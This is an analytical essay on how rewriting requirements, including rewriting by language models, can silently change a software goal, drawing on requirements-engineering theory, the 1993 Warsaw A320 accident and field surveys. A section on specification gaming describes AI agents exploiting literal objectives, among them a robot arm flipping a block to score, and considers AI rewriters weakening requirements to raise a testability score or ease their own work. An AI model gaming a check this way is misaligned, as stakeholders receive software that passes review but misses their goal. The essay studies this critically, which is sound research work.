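# Specification gaming and requirements engineering: can an AI rewrite of a requirement change the goal?

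## Goals, requirements, specifications and what a rewrite can change

Requirements engineering is the part of software development in which people work out what a system should achieve, write it down, and check the result before others build from it. Requirements rarely stay as first written. Analysts tidy them or edit them to fit a house style, and language models now rewrite them too, usually to improve their quality. These edits can change what the software does, and people easily miss the change because the new text often reads better than the old.

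Take a clinic that wants new booking software. Its manager writes:

> Patients should always hear about a cancelled appointment before they set out, so nobody makes a wasted trip.

One rewriter (a person, a tool or a language model that edits a requirement before anyone acts on it) returns this:

> Whenever the clinic cancels an appointment, the patient shall hear of the cancellation before setting out for the clinic.

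Another returns this:

> When the clinic cancels an appointment, the booking system shall send the patient a text message within 15 minutes.

Both versions name the event that triggers the duty, and both replace a soft "should" with a firm "shall". The text-message version is also much easier to test, since a tester only has to cancel an appointment and time the message. But a patient who sets out ten minutes after the cancellation may already be on the bus when the message arrives, and a patient with only a landline gets nothing useful. In both cases the software meets the requirement, but the manager still has an annoyed patient at the desk. The text-message version also rules out having a receptionist ring the patient at once instead of sending a text, which the manager would have been happy with.

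The "before setting out" version is a faithful rewrite, meaning it accepts and rejects the same behaviour as the stakeholder meant the original to. (A stakeholder is a person or body whose needs the software is meant to serve.) The manager never wrote who does the cancelling. The rewriter assumed it was the clinic, and the rewrite is faithful only because the manager had the clinic's cancellations in mind. If relatives can cancel on a patient's behalf, and the manager was worried about that too, the same sentence is unfaithful. Comparing the two texts can't settle whether the rewrite is faithful, because that depends on what the manager meant.

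### Four kinds of statement and one condition

The usual vocabulary for describing what went wrong in the text-message version comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who published "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" in 1997. Zave recalls that the two felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood some basic issues, including what it means to refine a requirement. Their framework starts by distinguishing two grammatical moods. As the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page summarises it, a statement in the indicative mood describes the world as it is without the machine or in spite of it, while one in the optative mood describes the world as people would like it to be because of the machine.

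A requirement is a written statement of a condition that the stakeholder wants the system to bring about in the world outside the computer. A specification states what the software itself must do, in terms of things the software can detect or control. Both are optative, meaning that they describe what is wanted. A domain assumption is indicative, meaning that it describes what is believed to be true of the outside world. It is needed to conclude that software that meets the specification will satisfy the requirement. The underlying goal is what the stakeholder wants to be true, whether or not anyone has written it down.

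The clinic's goal is that people don't make wasted trips. The "before setting out" version is a requirement, because it concerns patients' movements, which no booking system can observe. The text-message version is a specification, so the second rewriter changed the kind of statement as well as its wording. Somebody has to make that change before a programmer can start work, but it needs a justification, and Zave and Jackson describe the form the justification should take.

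In *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, Jureta (2015) quotes their five conditions for finished requirements work. R stands for the requirements, K for the domain knowledge and S for the specification.

1. The customer has accepted each requirement in R, and has accepted R as a whole as covering everything the customer wants.
2. Someone has checked that each statement in K is true of the environment.
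3. S places no constraint on the environment, mentions only actions and states that the machine shares with it, and does not refer to the future.
4. A proof shows that K, S ⊢ R.
5. A proof shows that S and K are consistent.

The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on its right can be proved from the statements on its left. The formula therefore means that if the world is as K describes and the software satisfies S, the requirement holds. The consistency condition is needed because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a specification that contradicted K would "prove" every requirement.

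A customer checks R by reading it, and somebody checks K by looking at the world. Both checks are informal, and only the middle of the argument is a proof. Rewriting R after the customer has accepted it quietly voids the first condition until the customer reads the new wording.

*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), from a University of Waterloo course, adds the goal as a further link, R ⊢ G. This link can be proved only if someone has written the goal down. When the goal exists only in the stakeholder's head, the remaining way to check the requirements against it is to ask the stakeholder.

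### Where an edit does damage

Godfrey and colleagues use the example of a railway crossing, where the requirement (R) is that the gate is down whenever a train is in the crossing. The specification could be that the controller starts lowering the gate by the time an approaching train is 200 metres away. To show that this satisfies R, we need two domain assumptions, that the gate comes down in 10 seconds and that trains travel slower than 72 km/h (200 metres in 10 seconds). A train under that speed takes more than 10 seconds to reach the crossing, so the gate is down in time and R is satisfied.

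Now let a rewriter loose on the specification.

Changing 200 metres to 150 weakens S, because the statement now permits more behaviour. A train at 70 km/h covers 150 metres in under eight seconds and reaches the gate while it is still moving. Anyone who reruns the proof will find the gap, but few people do so after what looks like an editorial change.

Changing 200 metres to 600 strengthens S, so that it permits less. Whatever follows from a statement also follows from a stronger one, so the proof still holds and the change is harder to catch. The road now stays shut for at least half a minute before every train, an effect R does not cover. If traffic flow was part of the goal and nobody wrote it down, logic cannot reveal the loss. The formal check can expose a strengthening only when the new S contradicts K, for instance because the sensors reach no further than 250 metres.

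A rewriter can also replace S with a clear, measurable statement about a different property, such as "The controller shall report each approaching train to the signaller within one second." Or a rewriter can replace K while the duty looks the same. If the new text has the gate start to lower when "the trackside sensor registers a train" at the 200-metre post, the argument depends on the sensor registering every train, a new assumption that nobody wrote into K.

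Sets can express most of this. Let B(X) be the set of behaviours that a statement X permits, and M the set that the stakeholder meant to permit. A rewrite X′ is faithful when B(X′) = M. It weakens X when B(X) is a proper subset of B(X′), and strengthens X when B(X′) is a proper subset of B(X). It shifts X when neither set contains the other. The text-message version is a shift because it permits the late text on the bus and excludes the phone call. A change to K may leave B(S) the same but change whether those behaviours still achieve anything.

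The replaced assumption matters because an argument can be valid at every step and still give a dangerous result if the assumption is false. *From Worlds to Machines*, by Axel van Lamsweerde, gives the example of a car whose handbrake releases automatically. The requirement is that the brake releases when the motor speeds up. The specification sets a control variable to "off" when a motor variable reads "up". Two assumptions link these variables to the physical brake and motor, and replacing the variables with the physical conditions gives the requirement. The higher-level goal is that the brake releases exactly when the driver wants to start. Meeting it depends on two more assumptions, that the motor speeds up exactly when someone presses the accelerator and that drivers press it exactly when they want to start. The first is false because the air conditioner also speeds up the motor, so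 on a hot day the brake can release when the driver doesn't want to start. The aircraft landing accident in the next section involves a similar assumption.

Van Lamsweerde distinguishes statements of what people want, which they can negotiate, weaken or find an alternative to, from statements of how the world is, which they can't. So an edit to K, which describes the world, amounts to a new factual claim, even if it looks like a change of wording.

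When the domain knowledge (K) and the specification (S) do not together establish the requirement (R), Godfrey and colleagues list three possible repairs: strengthen the specification, assume more about the domain, or weaken the requirement. None of these is wrong in itself. Engineers make all three kinds of change routinely, and someone decides on each change and is accountable for it. The trouble with an unfaithful rewrite is that it makes such a change under the label of clearer wording, without anyone having decided on it.

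Jureta adds a reason to expect trouble from tools that work on one sentence at a time. Jureta points out that without R, any specification consistent with the facts counts as a solution, and that without K, so do specifications written with no regard to the environment. A tool that receives only a specification and returns a better-sounding one has neither R nor K.

### Specification gaming and three things that resemble it

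Specification gaming is the standard term in AI research for behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). The paper's lead example is a simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of stacking the red block, the arm flipped it over, which raised the bottom face. Krakovna and colleagues blame the reward, not the learning algorithm, which had worked well. They also warn that a slight error in the reward matters more as algorithms improve, since a stronger algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss.

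Some of their cases are failures of K, though they don't use that term. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the floor, because the task relied on wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics. They write that such assumptions are often "details that simply never occurred to the designer".

Krakovna and colleagues also note that designers commonly assume the agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. This assumption is false for an AI rewriter, because its task is to change the specification.

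Not every unfaithful rewrite is gaming, because the same text can come about in at least four different ways. The clinic's text-message sentence, for example, might have come about in any of them.

The rewriter may have misread the manager's "hear about" as "receive a text". Asking the rewriter what the original requires, outside the rewriting task, would test this. If it misread the original, it will give the wrong reading there too, and adding one clarifying sentence to the source should fix the error. Misreadings should also vary, with some stricter than the original and some looser.

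The model may instead have understood the requirement and added scope. Sentences of this type tend to include a deadline, so it added one. More generally, *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) reports that scenarios a model generates from short requirements can include assumptions, for example about data, that the originals never stated. To find such additions, someone can check whether each clause of the rewrite comes from a line in the original or a remark by the stakeholder. An added clause has no such source. Clarifying the original may not remove the addition, since the model didn't misunderstand it.

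A third possible explanation for the change is that it made the task easier. Working out when a patient leaves home is hard, and sending a text is trivial. One example proves little, because a misreading can also make a task easier by chance. Stronger evidence would be that, across many requirements, hard ones lose more in the rewrite than easy ones, and lose even more when the rewriter must build the result itself than when someone else will.

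Specification gaming also requires a score or check that rewards the change. Suppose the clinic runs every requirement through a tool that grades testability and sends back anything under 80 out of 100. The text-message version passes, and the "before setting out" version may not. To establish gaming, one can remove the score or make it reward a different property, keep everything else the same, and see whether the rewrites change accordingly. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming in terms of behaviour and its outcome, so one need not show that the model intended anything.

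The categories overlap. Weakening a requirement can both make the work easier and raise the score, and then only an experiment on the check can distinguish the two. If a study reports only that the meaning changed, the evidence supports no stronger label than "unfaithful rewrite".

### Where language models do the rewriting

Language models are now used at several points between a stakeholder's request and the finished software. They improve user stories, which are short requirements in the form "As a [role], I want [capability] so that [benefit]", often with acceptance criteria. They edit requirements to follow writing rules, and they refine bug reports before a person or another model attempts the repair. They draft the specifications that coding agents implement, and they translate English requirements into formal logic so that a proof tool can analyze them.

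In a review they describe as not systematic, Breaux and Singhal looked at research since 2020 in the main software engineering venues and found models used for nearly every requirements task, from interviewing stakeholders to tracing requirements into code. They observe that researchers who use models to generate requirements artifacts mostly treat the artifact as the end product and do not study what happens downstream. Such a study would not reveal an unfaithful sentence. Breaux and Singhal also cite research in which people trust a text more when it takes less effort to read, whether or not it is valid. If so, a rewriter who makes a requirement easier to read also makes readers less wary of errors in it.

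Ambiguity in a specification matters more when a machine acts on the text. Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, discuss specification-driven development, in which the specification is the main artifact and a model generates the code from it. A misreading of an ambiguous sentence can then spread into the code, the tests and the documentation, and the tests will agree with the code because both contain the same mistake. They use the term "Specification Overfitting" for software that closely matches the explicit specification but fails to solve the problem behind it. The paper offers more argument than measurement, and it assumes a human writes the specification. A model that rewrites the specification first adds another step where a misreading can enter.

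### What the quality checklists ask for

Most of this rewriting is meant to satisfy a quality checklist, which sets out the properties a requirement is scored on. Three of these properties come up repeatedly.

INVEST is the lightest set of criteria. Bill Wake devised it in 2003 for user stories, and the letters stand for independent, negotiable, valuable, estimable, small and testable. Stories should not overlap, and a team should be able to build them in any order. A negotiable story records only the essence, and the customer and programmer work out the details together. A story should be valuable to the customer in particular, clear enough to estimate and small enough to finish in a few weeks at most. The customer should also understand it well enough to write a test for it. When a story fails one of the criteria, the Agile Alliance's *Agile Glossary* suggests that the team reword it or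 write a new one.

Two of the INVEST criteria, negotiable and testable, are in tension. A person handles this easily, but a rewriter working alone may not. The quickest way to make a story testable is to fill in the details, which Wake wanted the team to settle in conversation. Wake later answered the title question of XP123's *All You Need is INVEST?* with a flat no, and called the acronym a small tool that depends on the conversation around it.

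The summary sheet to the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) lists fifteen characteristics, nine for individual statements and six for sets of them, along with 42 rules. An individual statement should be necessary, appropriate to its level, unambiguous, complete, singular, feasible, verifiable, correct and conforming to an agreed pattern. Many of the rules are good sense, such as using the active voice, defining terms, and avoiding vague words like "adequate" and escape clauses like "where possible". Others can affect a requirement's meaning. Rule 20 is to avoid phrases that give a requirement's purpose, Rule 26 is to avoid unachievable absolutes such as "always" and "never", and Rule 34 is to use measurable performance targets.

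The clinic's text-message rewrite meets these rules better on most counts than the "before setting out" version, even though it is the unfaithful one. It has an explicit condition, a responsible system as its subject and a number, and it leaves out both the "always" and the purpose. The "before setting out" version has no number, and it uses "before", which Rule 35 lists among the indefinite time words to avoid. INCOSE's rules do cover the text-message version's fault, since Rule 31 discourages naming an implementation, such as a text message, without a reason. They also don't require weakening a universal claim, because Rule 32 recommends "each" where the author really means every case. Whether the rules favour the unfaithful version therefore depends largely on which ones a rewriter applies and how mechanically.

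INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023) separates verification of a requirement, which checks its form against the rules, from validation, which checks whether it conveys the intent of its source. A well-formed statement can still address the wrong need. Many automated tools score requirements on a subset of the rules, and a project may require a certain score to pass a review. Such a condition would make specification gaming in the strict sense possible. INCOSE wrote in July 2023 that no AI tool could do the analysis of intent and that the project team had to do it by hand. Language models have improved since then, and a current one can compare a rewrite with its source, but it still has no access to an intention that nobody wrote down.

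The third checklist is in an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, whose current edition is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018). The standard covers the whole process of requirements work and the documents it should produce. It lists nine characteristics for individual requirements, with the same names as INCOSE's nine. The software vendor Modern Requirements explains "correct" as accurately representing what stakeholders need, and "verifiable" as free of subjective language such as "user-friendly". The standard's outlines for system and software requirements documents each include a section for assumptions and dependencies, where K can be recorded. A NASA checklist goes further and calls for an intelligible rationale with every requirement, including any assumptions, which someone should confirm before the team freezes the text.

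The three checklists and NASA's differ most over the purpose clause. The user story template keeps it, NASA wants the rationale recorded alongside the requirement, and INCOSE's Rule 20 removes it from the sentence, though the reason can still be recorded in the attributes that INCOSE attaches to a statement. In the clinic's case, the goal was written down only in the clause "so nobody makes a wasted trip". A programmer who saw that clause next to the text-message version would have had a fair chance of asking about the patient on the bus.

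A rewriter can at least attempt to satisfy most items on these lists from the sentence alone, but "valuable" and "correct" require the stakeholder. Whether rewriters in practice raise the score while serving the goal less well is an empirical question, and we can reason about it from older evidence. Each of the next four sections ends with a numbered prediction, and later sections test these predictions on language models.

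## The 1993 Warsaw landing accident and the assumptions a specification leaves out

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320, flight 2904 from Frankfurt, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board, the captain in command and a passenger, died, and 51 were seriously injured. Requirements engineers often use the accident to show how software can meet its specification and still fail.

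The Polish investigators' report, transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), describes the landing second by second. Earlier aircraft had reported windshear (a sudden change of wind), so the crew flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The right main wheels touched down on a few millimetres of water, 770 metres along the runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. The flight recorder did not register the left main wheels on the ground until nine seconds and 755 metres later.

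For those nine seconds the crew had almost nothing to slow the aircraft with. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, found they didn't work and asked the other pilot to help. The crew selected full reverse thrust, which turns the engines' airflow forwards, but the reversers only began to move eight seconds later. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift and so press the wheels onto the runway, also stayed down. By the time all three worked, too little runway remained to stop. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

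Nothing on the aircraft had broken. Reverse thrust is catastrophic in flight, so the A320's designers had locked it until sensor signals indicated a landing, and the crew could not override the lock. In the summary reproduced in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the investigators attributed the delay to a very light touchdown and a left landing gear leg that had not compressed far enough to register as a landing. According to O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, the inquiry showed that the braking software had followed its specification.

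### The derivation and the step that fails

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, gives the usual reconstruction and credits the example to Michael Jackson. It has four statements.

- R1, the requirement: reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S1, the specification: reverse thrust is available exactly when the wheel pulses are on.
- D1, a domain assumption: the wheel pulses are on exactly when the wheels are turning.
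- D2, a domain assumption: the wheels are turning exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The software can't detect "moving on the runway", but it can detect pulses from sensors on the wheels, so S1 mentions only the pulses. Write E for "reverse thrust is available", P for "pulses on", T for "wheels turning" and M for "moving on the runway". The argument is then a chain:

E ⇔ P (by S1), P ⇔ T (by D1), T ⇔ M (by D2), and therefore E ⇔ M, which is R1.

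This is a valid proof of the kind Zave and Jackson ask for. But if the runway is covered by a film of water, the tyres can aquaplane, which means they slide on the water without gripping the runway, and the wheels don't spin up. M is then true and T is false, so the premise T ⇔ M is false. By D1 the pulses are off, and by S1 reverse thrust is unavailable. The aircraft is moving on the runway without reverse thrust, so R1 is false even though the software satisfies S1.

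D2 combines two claims. The system relies on the first, T ⇒ M (the wheels turn only on the runway), to keep reverse thrust off in the air. It relies on the second, M ⇒ T (the wheels always turn on the runway), to give the pilot reverse thrust after landing. Aquaplaning makes only the second claim false, so an engineer who loosens S1 to allow for it must take care not to permit reverse thrust in the air.

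It is easy to lose one of these halves in English. Easterbrook's wording of R1 allows reverse thrust only while the aircraft is moving on the runway and rules it out the rest of the time. Taken literally, both clauses forbid reverse thrust off the runway and neither requires it on the runway, so the Warsaw landing satisfied R1 as worded. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* uses the same example but writes the goal as "moving on the runway implies reverse thrust enabled". This states only the other half, so a system that left reverse thrust enabled for the whole flight would satisfy it. Readers of either version fill in the missing half because they know what reverse thrust is for.

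Testing the software against S1 would not have exposed the problem, because reverse thrust responds as S1 requires when testers switch the pulses on and off. Easterbrook notes that a machine could in principle also check the step from S1 to R1, but that check would assume that D2 is true.

### Where the textbook version simplifies

The real A320 had a different test for each device, as the system description in the University of Bielefeld transcription sets out. (The struts are the shock absorbers in the landing gear legs.)

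| Device | Condition for it to work once the crew selects it |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main struts compressed, or wheel speed above 72 knots at both main landing gears |
| Thrust reversers | Both main struts compressed |
| Wheel brakes | Wheel speed at both main landing gears above 80% of a computed reference speed |

So reverse thrust did not depend on wheel rotation, and D2 is the wrong assumption for it. The designers needed to assume instead that an aircraft moving on the runway has both main struts compressed. That was also false at Warsaw, so the argument has the same form with a different false premise. Van Lamsweerde writes only that the accident "might have resulted" from the assumption about turning wheels.

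The struts stayed extended because the aircraft's wings were still carrying most of its weight. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimates that when the nose wheel came down, at an airspeed of 149 knots, the wings were carrying 49.5 tonnes and the wheels only 9.3. Compressing both struts takes about 12.6 tonnes, or 6.3 for each. The crew had also banked the aircraft to counter a crosswind, which put the load on the right leg. Leyman calculates that even with the wings level, the braking sequence would have started about four seconds late. Aquaplaning does matter for the brakes and spoilers, because wheels that don't spin up satisfy neither the brakes' test nor the spoilers' second condition.

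The investigators attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decision to continue the landing despite an excessive tailwind and a late touchdown, when they could still have climbed away and tried again. They listed the design of the braking systems and limited guidance on landing distances as secondary factors that had affected the crew's actions. They also noted worn tyres, delayed wind data in the control tower and an embankment missing from the published airport information.

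Leyman's model gives some idea of how much each factor mattered. With a more permissive trigger (one main gear plus the nose gear, as on the later A330 and A340) and everything else unchanged, the aircraft would have stopped at 2,745 metres. With the original trigger but the airspeed held to the limit in Lufthansa's manual, it would have stopped at 2,700. Either change would have been just enough to stop it within the 2,830 metres of runway available. The false assumption was therefore one of several things that had to go wrong, and Leyman concludes that it isn't profitable to isolate one cause.

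### Obstacle analysis

Could anyone have found the false assumption before the accident? Van Lamsweerde and Letier developed obstacle analysis for this purpose, on the grounds that first drafts of goals and assumptions tend to be too ideal. An obstacle to a statement G is a condition O that meets two tests, given the known facts about the domain (Dom):

1. O and Dom together imply that G is false.
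2. O is consistent with Dom, so it could actually happen.

To find obstacles, an analyst negates the statement and works backwards to what would make the negation true. Van Lamsweerde and Letier apply this method to the assumption that an aircraft moving on the runway has its wheels turning. The negation is that at some moment the aircraft is moving on the runway without its wheels turning. The analyst then lists the conditions needed for the wheels to turn: they must be out, nothing may be blocking them, and the aircraft must not be aquaplaning. Negating each condition gives three obstacles, and the third, aquaplaning, is the one in the textbook account of Warsaw.

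To check whether the list is complete, the analyst then writes down the leftover case, in which the wheels are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning, but still don't turn. The list is complete if the domain experts are sure that this can't happen, and otherwise they keep looking.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier were writing after the accident, so one can object that they listed aquaplaning with the benefit of hindsight. They accept the general point and stress that completeness is relative to what people know about the domain. A team that had never thought about water would have found only the first two obstacles and the leftover case. The leftover case would still be useful, because the team would have to ask what else could stop the wheels from turning, and a pilot in the room might know.

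The same method works on the assumption that the real reversers relied on. Its negation is that the aircraft is moving on the runway with at least one strut extended. Each strut needs about 6.3 tonnes on it to compress, so the obstacles include a landing fast enough for the wings to keep carrying the weight and a bank that loads only one leg. Neither is far-fetched, since Lufthansa's manual let pilots add up to 20 knots in windshear, and Leyman notes that touching down on one wheel apparently followed company practice in a crosswind. Both are most likely in bad weather, when the runway may be wet and stopping distance matters most. An analyst who consulted the flight manual had a decent chance of finding both obstacles.

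After finding an obstacle, a team must decide how to respond. Easterbrook imagines mice in the wheel compartment turning the wheels during flight, which would violate D2, but most teams would accept that risk. For more likely obstacles, van Lamsweerde and Letier's options include preventing the obstacle, weakening the goal, giving the job to a different person or device, and limiting the damage. Leyman heard informally that Lufthansa recommended less flap in extreme weather and that Airbus added logic to reduce lift somewhat at touchdown. Both measures keep the lock and make a landed aircraft more likely to compress its struts.

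### An edit that drops a qualifier

The investigators' findings don't indicate that anyone had reworded a specification before the Warsaw accident. The accident is still relevant to rewriting because the reasons for a specification's wording may be kept outside the specification. Jackson (1997) argues in *The meaning of requirements* that a specification should give programmers enough information to build the machine without knowing more about the environment. This is a sensible division of labour, but it means that a well-made specification can leave out the reason for every word in it. Someone who receives only the specification can't tell whether a qualifier was chosen carefully or is just clumsy wording.

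Here is a constructed example, loosely based on the A320's spoilers. An aircraft maker's specification contains this sentence:

> The ground spoilers shall remain locked unless both main struts are compressed or wheel speed is above 72 knots at both main landing gears.

An editor whose job is to make the document clearer returns this:

> The ground spoilers shall remain locked unless both main struts are compressed or wheel speed is above 72 knots.

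The new sentence is shorter and reads better, but it drops "at both main landing gears", which looked like a remark about where the sensors are. A programmer who follows it will write code that releases the lock when either sensor reads above 72. Suppose the engineer who wrote the original asked for both because a wheel-speed sensor occasionally gives a false high reading in flight and two sensors almost never fail together, but never wrote this reason down.

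Let C mean that both struts are compressed, and let W₁ and W₂ mean that the left and right sensors read above 72 knots. The original lock releases on C ∨ (W₁ ∧ W₂), and the edited one, as the programmer read it, on C ∨ W₁ ∨ W₂. The unwritten assumption is that in flight C is false and at most one of W₁ and W₂ is true. Under that assumption, the original lock never releases in the air, but the edited one releases as soon as either sensor falsely reads above 72 knots. The edit weakens the specification, yet the edited lock may even do better in landing tests, since the spoilers will sometimes come up sooner after a one-wheel touchdown. Someone using obstacle analysis would find the problem only if the assumption about the sensors had been listed first.

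Slips like this turn up in careful work. Leyman, restating the A320's logic for readers who haven't seen the official report, writes that one main wheel on the ground and a wheel speed of 72 knots are enough to release both the spoilers and the reversers. In the investigators' system description, the spoilers require that speed at both main gears, and wheel speed cannot release the reversers. The investigators also contradict themselves about the wheel brakes, which depend on the 72-knot condition in their narrative but not in their system description. Nobody built an aircraft from these summaries, but a programmer working from Leyman's version would have allowed the spoilers and reversers to deploy in conditions where the system described by the investigators would have kept them locked.

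A qualifier is safer when the reason for it is recorded. *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003) gives a nuclear plant example that first requires the emergency injection signal to be on when and only when water pressure is low. Van Lamsweerde and Letier then add an exception for normal start-up and cool-down, because a second goal forbids injection in those phases. Without that second goal, the exception looks like a mistake in a safety rule, and a conscientious editor might well remove it. The formal version of their revised rule is correct, but the English version changes "when and only when" to "whenever" and low water pressure to "a loss of coolant". They also complain that efforts to make formal specifications more readable do nothing to explain why the requirements are there.

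A language model may protect a qualifier better than the imaginary editor when the reason for it is common engineering knowledge, since the model has probably read about aquaplaning. It doesn't have that advantage when the reason is known only within one project, as with the unreliable sensor. Losing a qualifier could weaken a requirement, as when a lock loses a condition, or strengthen it, as when a prohibition loses an exception. If missing reasons are the problem, rewriters should lose fewer qualifiers when they are given the reasons with the text. One accident and an invented sentence support this first prediction, but they can't show how common such omissions are.

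Prediction 1: a rewriter that sees only the text will sometimes remove or alter words whose purpose lies in an unstated assumption.

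## Field studies of software projects: unstated goals and changing requirements

After an aircraft ran off a runway at Warsaw, investigators spent months on the case and found the false assumption. Ordinary software projects rarely get such scrutiny. To learn how often things left unstated cause problems, researchers have interviewed developers, reviewed error reports and surveyed companies.

### What projects leave out

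On a large project, very few people may hold the knowledge that a specification depends on. Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988), in *A field study of the software design process for large systems*, interviewed people from 17 large projects and identified three problems that affected productivity and quality: thinly spread domain knowledge, fluctuating and conflicting requirements, and communication bottlenecks and breakdowns. Ralph Johnson, in *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*, a programmers' wiki page that quotes the paper at length, writes that most of the systems were military and took hundreds of people five years or more. Designers needed scenarios of how people would operate the system, but customers seldom passed these on. On about a third of the projects, one person, usually a senior systems engineer, had remarkable control over the outcome, and colleagues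 sometimes credited that person with having "saved" the system. One interviewee said that someone had spent "a hundred million dollars to get that knowledge in my head".

In Zave and Jackson's terms, these engineers held much of the domain knowledge (K) in their heads, and their projects lost it when they left. I would treat the one-third figure with some caution, because people remember projects as stories and tend to exaggerate individuals' contributions in interviews.

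In a 1993 paper, Robyn Lutz used error records rather than recollections to study the errors that testers had found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft software. According to a summary with the same title as the paper, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo had potentially significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced each of these errors from the fault in the program to the human error behind it, and then to the flaw in the process that had made the human error likely.

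About half of these faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were in functions that existed but did the wrong thing. Others were omitted operations, such as a missing check that input data was reasonable, or wrong values in a condition or limit. The main human error behind all these types of fault was failing to recognise or understand the requirements, and missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind. Faults at the interfaces between components mostly resulted from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. Developers lacked full documentation of how the hardware behaved.

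A requirement missing from the original document is not a rewriting error, but a rewriter that tries to make the document complete has to guess what the requirement was, with nothing in the text to go on. Lutz's figures may understate the problem because they include only errors that testing exposed, and tests based on the written requirements are poor at exposing missing ones.

However, Lutz also found that faults in the value of a condition or limit had a 73% chance of being safety-related. A document can usually state such a value outright, like the 200 metres in the railway example. So danger can come from small slips in explicit details as well as from what people leave out.

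Spacecraft software is unusual, and the best evidence on more ordinary companies comes from NaPiRE (Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering), a family of surveys that Daniel Méndez Fernández and Stefan Wagner started in 2012. Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, report on the 2014/15 round. They invited one representative from each company, or from each business unit in some large ones, and 228 in ten countries completed the questionnaire. Respondents chose their five most critical problems from a list of 21, explained the causes and effects in their own words, and marked any problem they considered a major cause of project failure. These were the five most cited:

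| Problem | Companies citing it | Of those, companies blaming it for project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 (39%) |
| Communication flaws between project team and customer | 93 (41%) | 45 (48%) |
| Moving targets (changing goals, processes or requirements) | 76 (33%) | 39 (51%) |
| Requirements too abstract | 76 (33%) | 28 (37%) |
| Not enough time | 72 (32%) | 24 (33%) |

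Incomplete or hidden requirements were also the only problem to rank in the top three for every combination of company size and development process. Of the 30 small agile companies, 18 cited the problem, even though agile teams rely more on conversation, which might be expected to reduce it. The result does not depend on Brazil, which supplied 74 of the 228 responses. *Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017) reports that 31 of the 74 Brazilian responses (42%) cited the problem, which leaves 78 of 154 (51%) for the other nine countries. In the Austrian and Brazilian answers, missing domain knowledge was among the most common causes of the problem, consistent with the findings of Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe.

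A quarter of the companies also cited stakeholders who have trouble separating requirements from solutions they already know. The clinic's text-message rewrite contains the same confusion, but it came from the rewriter rather than a stakeholder.

All of this is opinion from one person per company, and nobody checked it against project records. It is still better evidence than the more famous statistics on software failure, the best known of which come from the Standish Group's Chaos Report. That report attributes failed projects to causes such as missing user involvement. Méndez Fernández and colleagues write that serious design flaws undermine the report's validity, and that it investigates only failed projects. The second problem alone seriously weakens most arguments from those numbers, because learning that most failed projects lacked user involvement tells us little until we know how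 many successful ones lacked it too.

### Known but unsaid, or never thought of

NaPiRE's questionnaire puts "incomplete" and "hidden" requirements in one category, but a requirement can be missing for quite different reasons. The stakeholder may have known it and not mentioned it, or it may not have occurred to anyone. In *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi use a framework by Gervasi and others that separates four cases, with examples from their own interviews.

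- **Known known:** the customer has successfully passed the information to the analyst.
- **Known unknown:** the customer hasn't said it, but the analyst knows or suspects there is something to ask about. An analyst talking to an official who monitors EU projects knows that some monitoring process already exists.
- **Unknown known:** the customer could in principle say it but doesn't, and the analyst has no idea it exists. This is tacit knowledge. An art historian knew that many of the pictures he needed existed only on paper, and it came out only when the analyst asked which digital format they were in.
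- **Unknown unknown:** neither of them has it. A customer and an analyst discussed the functions and safety of a smart lift without either raising the question of certification.

Their formal definition of tacit knowledge concerns relevant information, k\*, that the customer has but can't express properly in the remark being made. The customer instead says something else, k, which is linked to k\* in the customer's mind, but the analyst can't work out k\* from it. On this definition, the remark often contains a clue to the unsaid information.

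Ferrari and colleagues looked for such clues in 34 simulated interviews. Seven software engineers and eleven experts in fields such as medicine and agronomy played the customers, using their own ideas for software. Ferrari played the analyst every time. He noted 232 remarks that seemed ambiguous because he couldn't make sense of them, could interpret them in more than one way, or had at first misunderstood them.

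One customer wanted to know how long it would be until the next bus, and then asked for a kind of mapping between the time left and where the bus was. Ferrari couldn't see why anyone who knew the waiting time would need the position. The customer explained that a long wait could mean either a distant bus or a traffic jam, and that in a jam it would be better to go to another street and travel some other way. The awkwardly worded request for a mapping was the only sign of this second goal.

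A rewriter might turn the awkward sentence into "The app shall display the number of minutes until the next bus arrives." This version is clear and testable, but it omits the one phrase that would have made a careful reader ask a question. Before anyone has asked about it, an ambiguous phrase may be the best evidence of what the stakeholder left out. Most quality checklists list ambiguity as a defect, which is right for a finished document.

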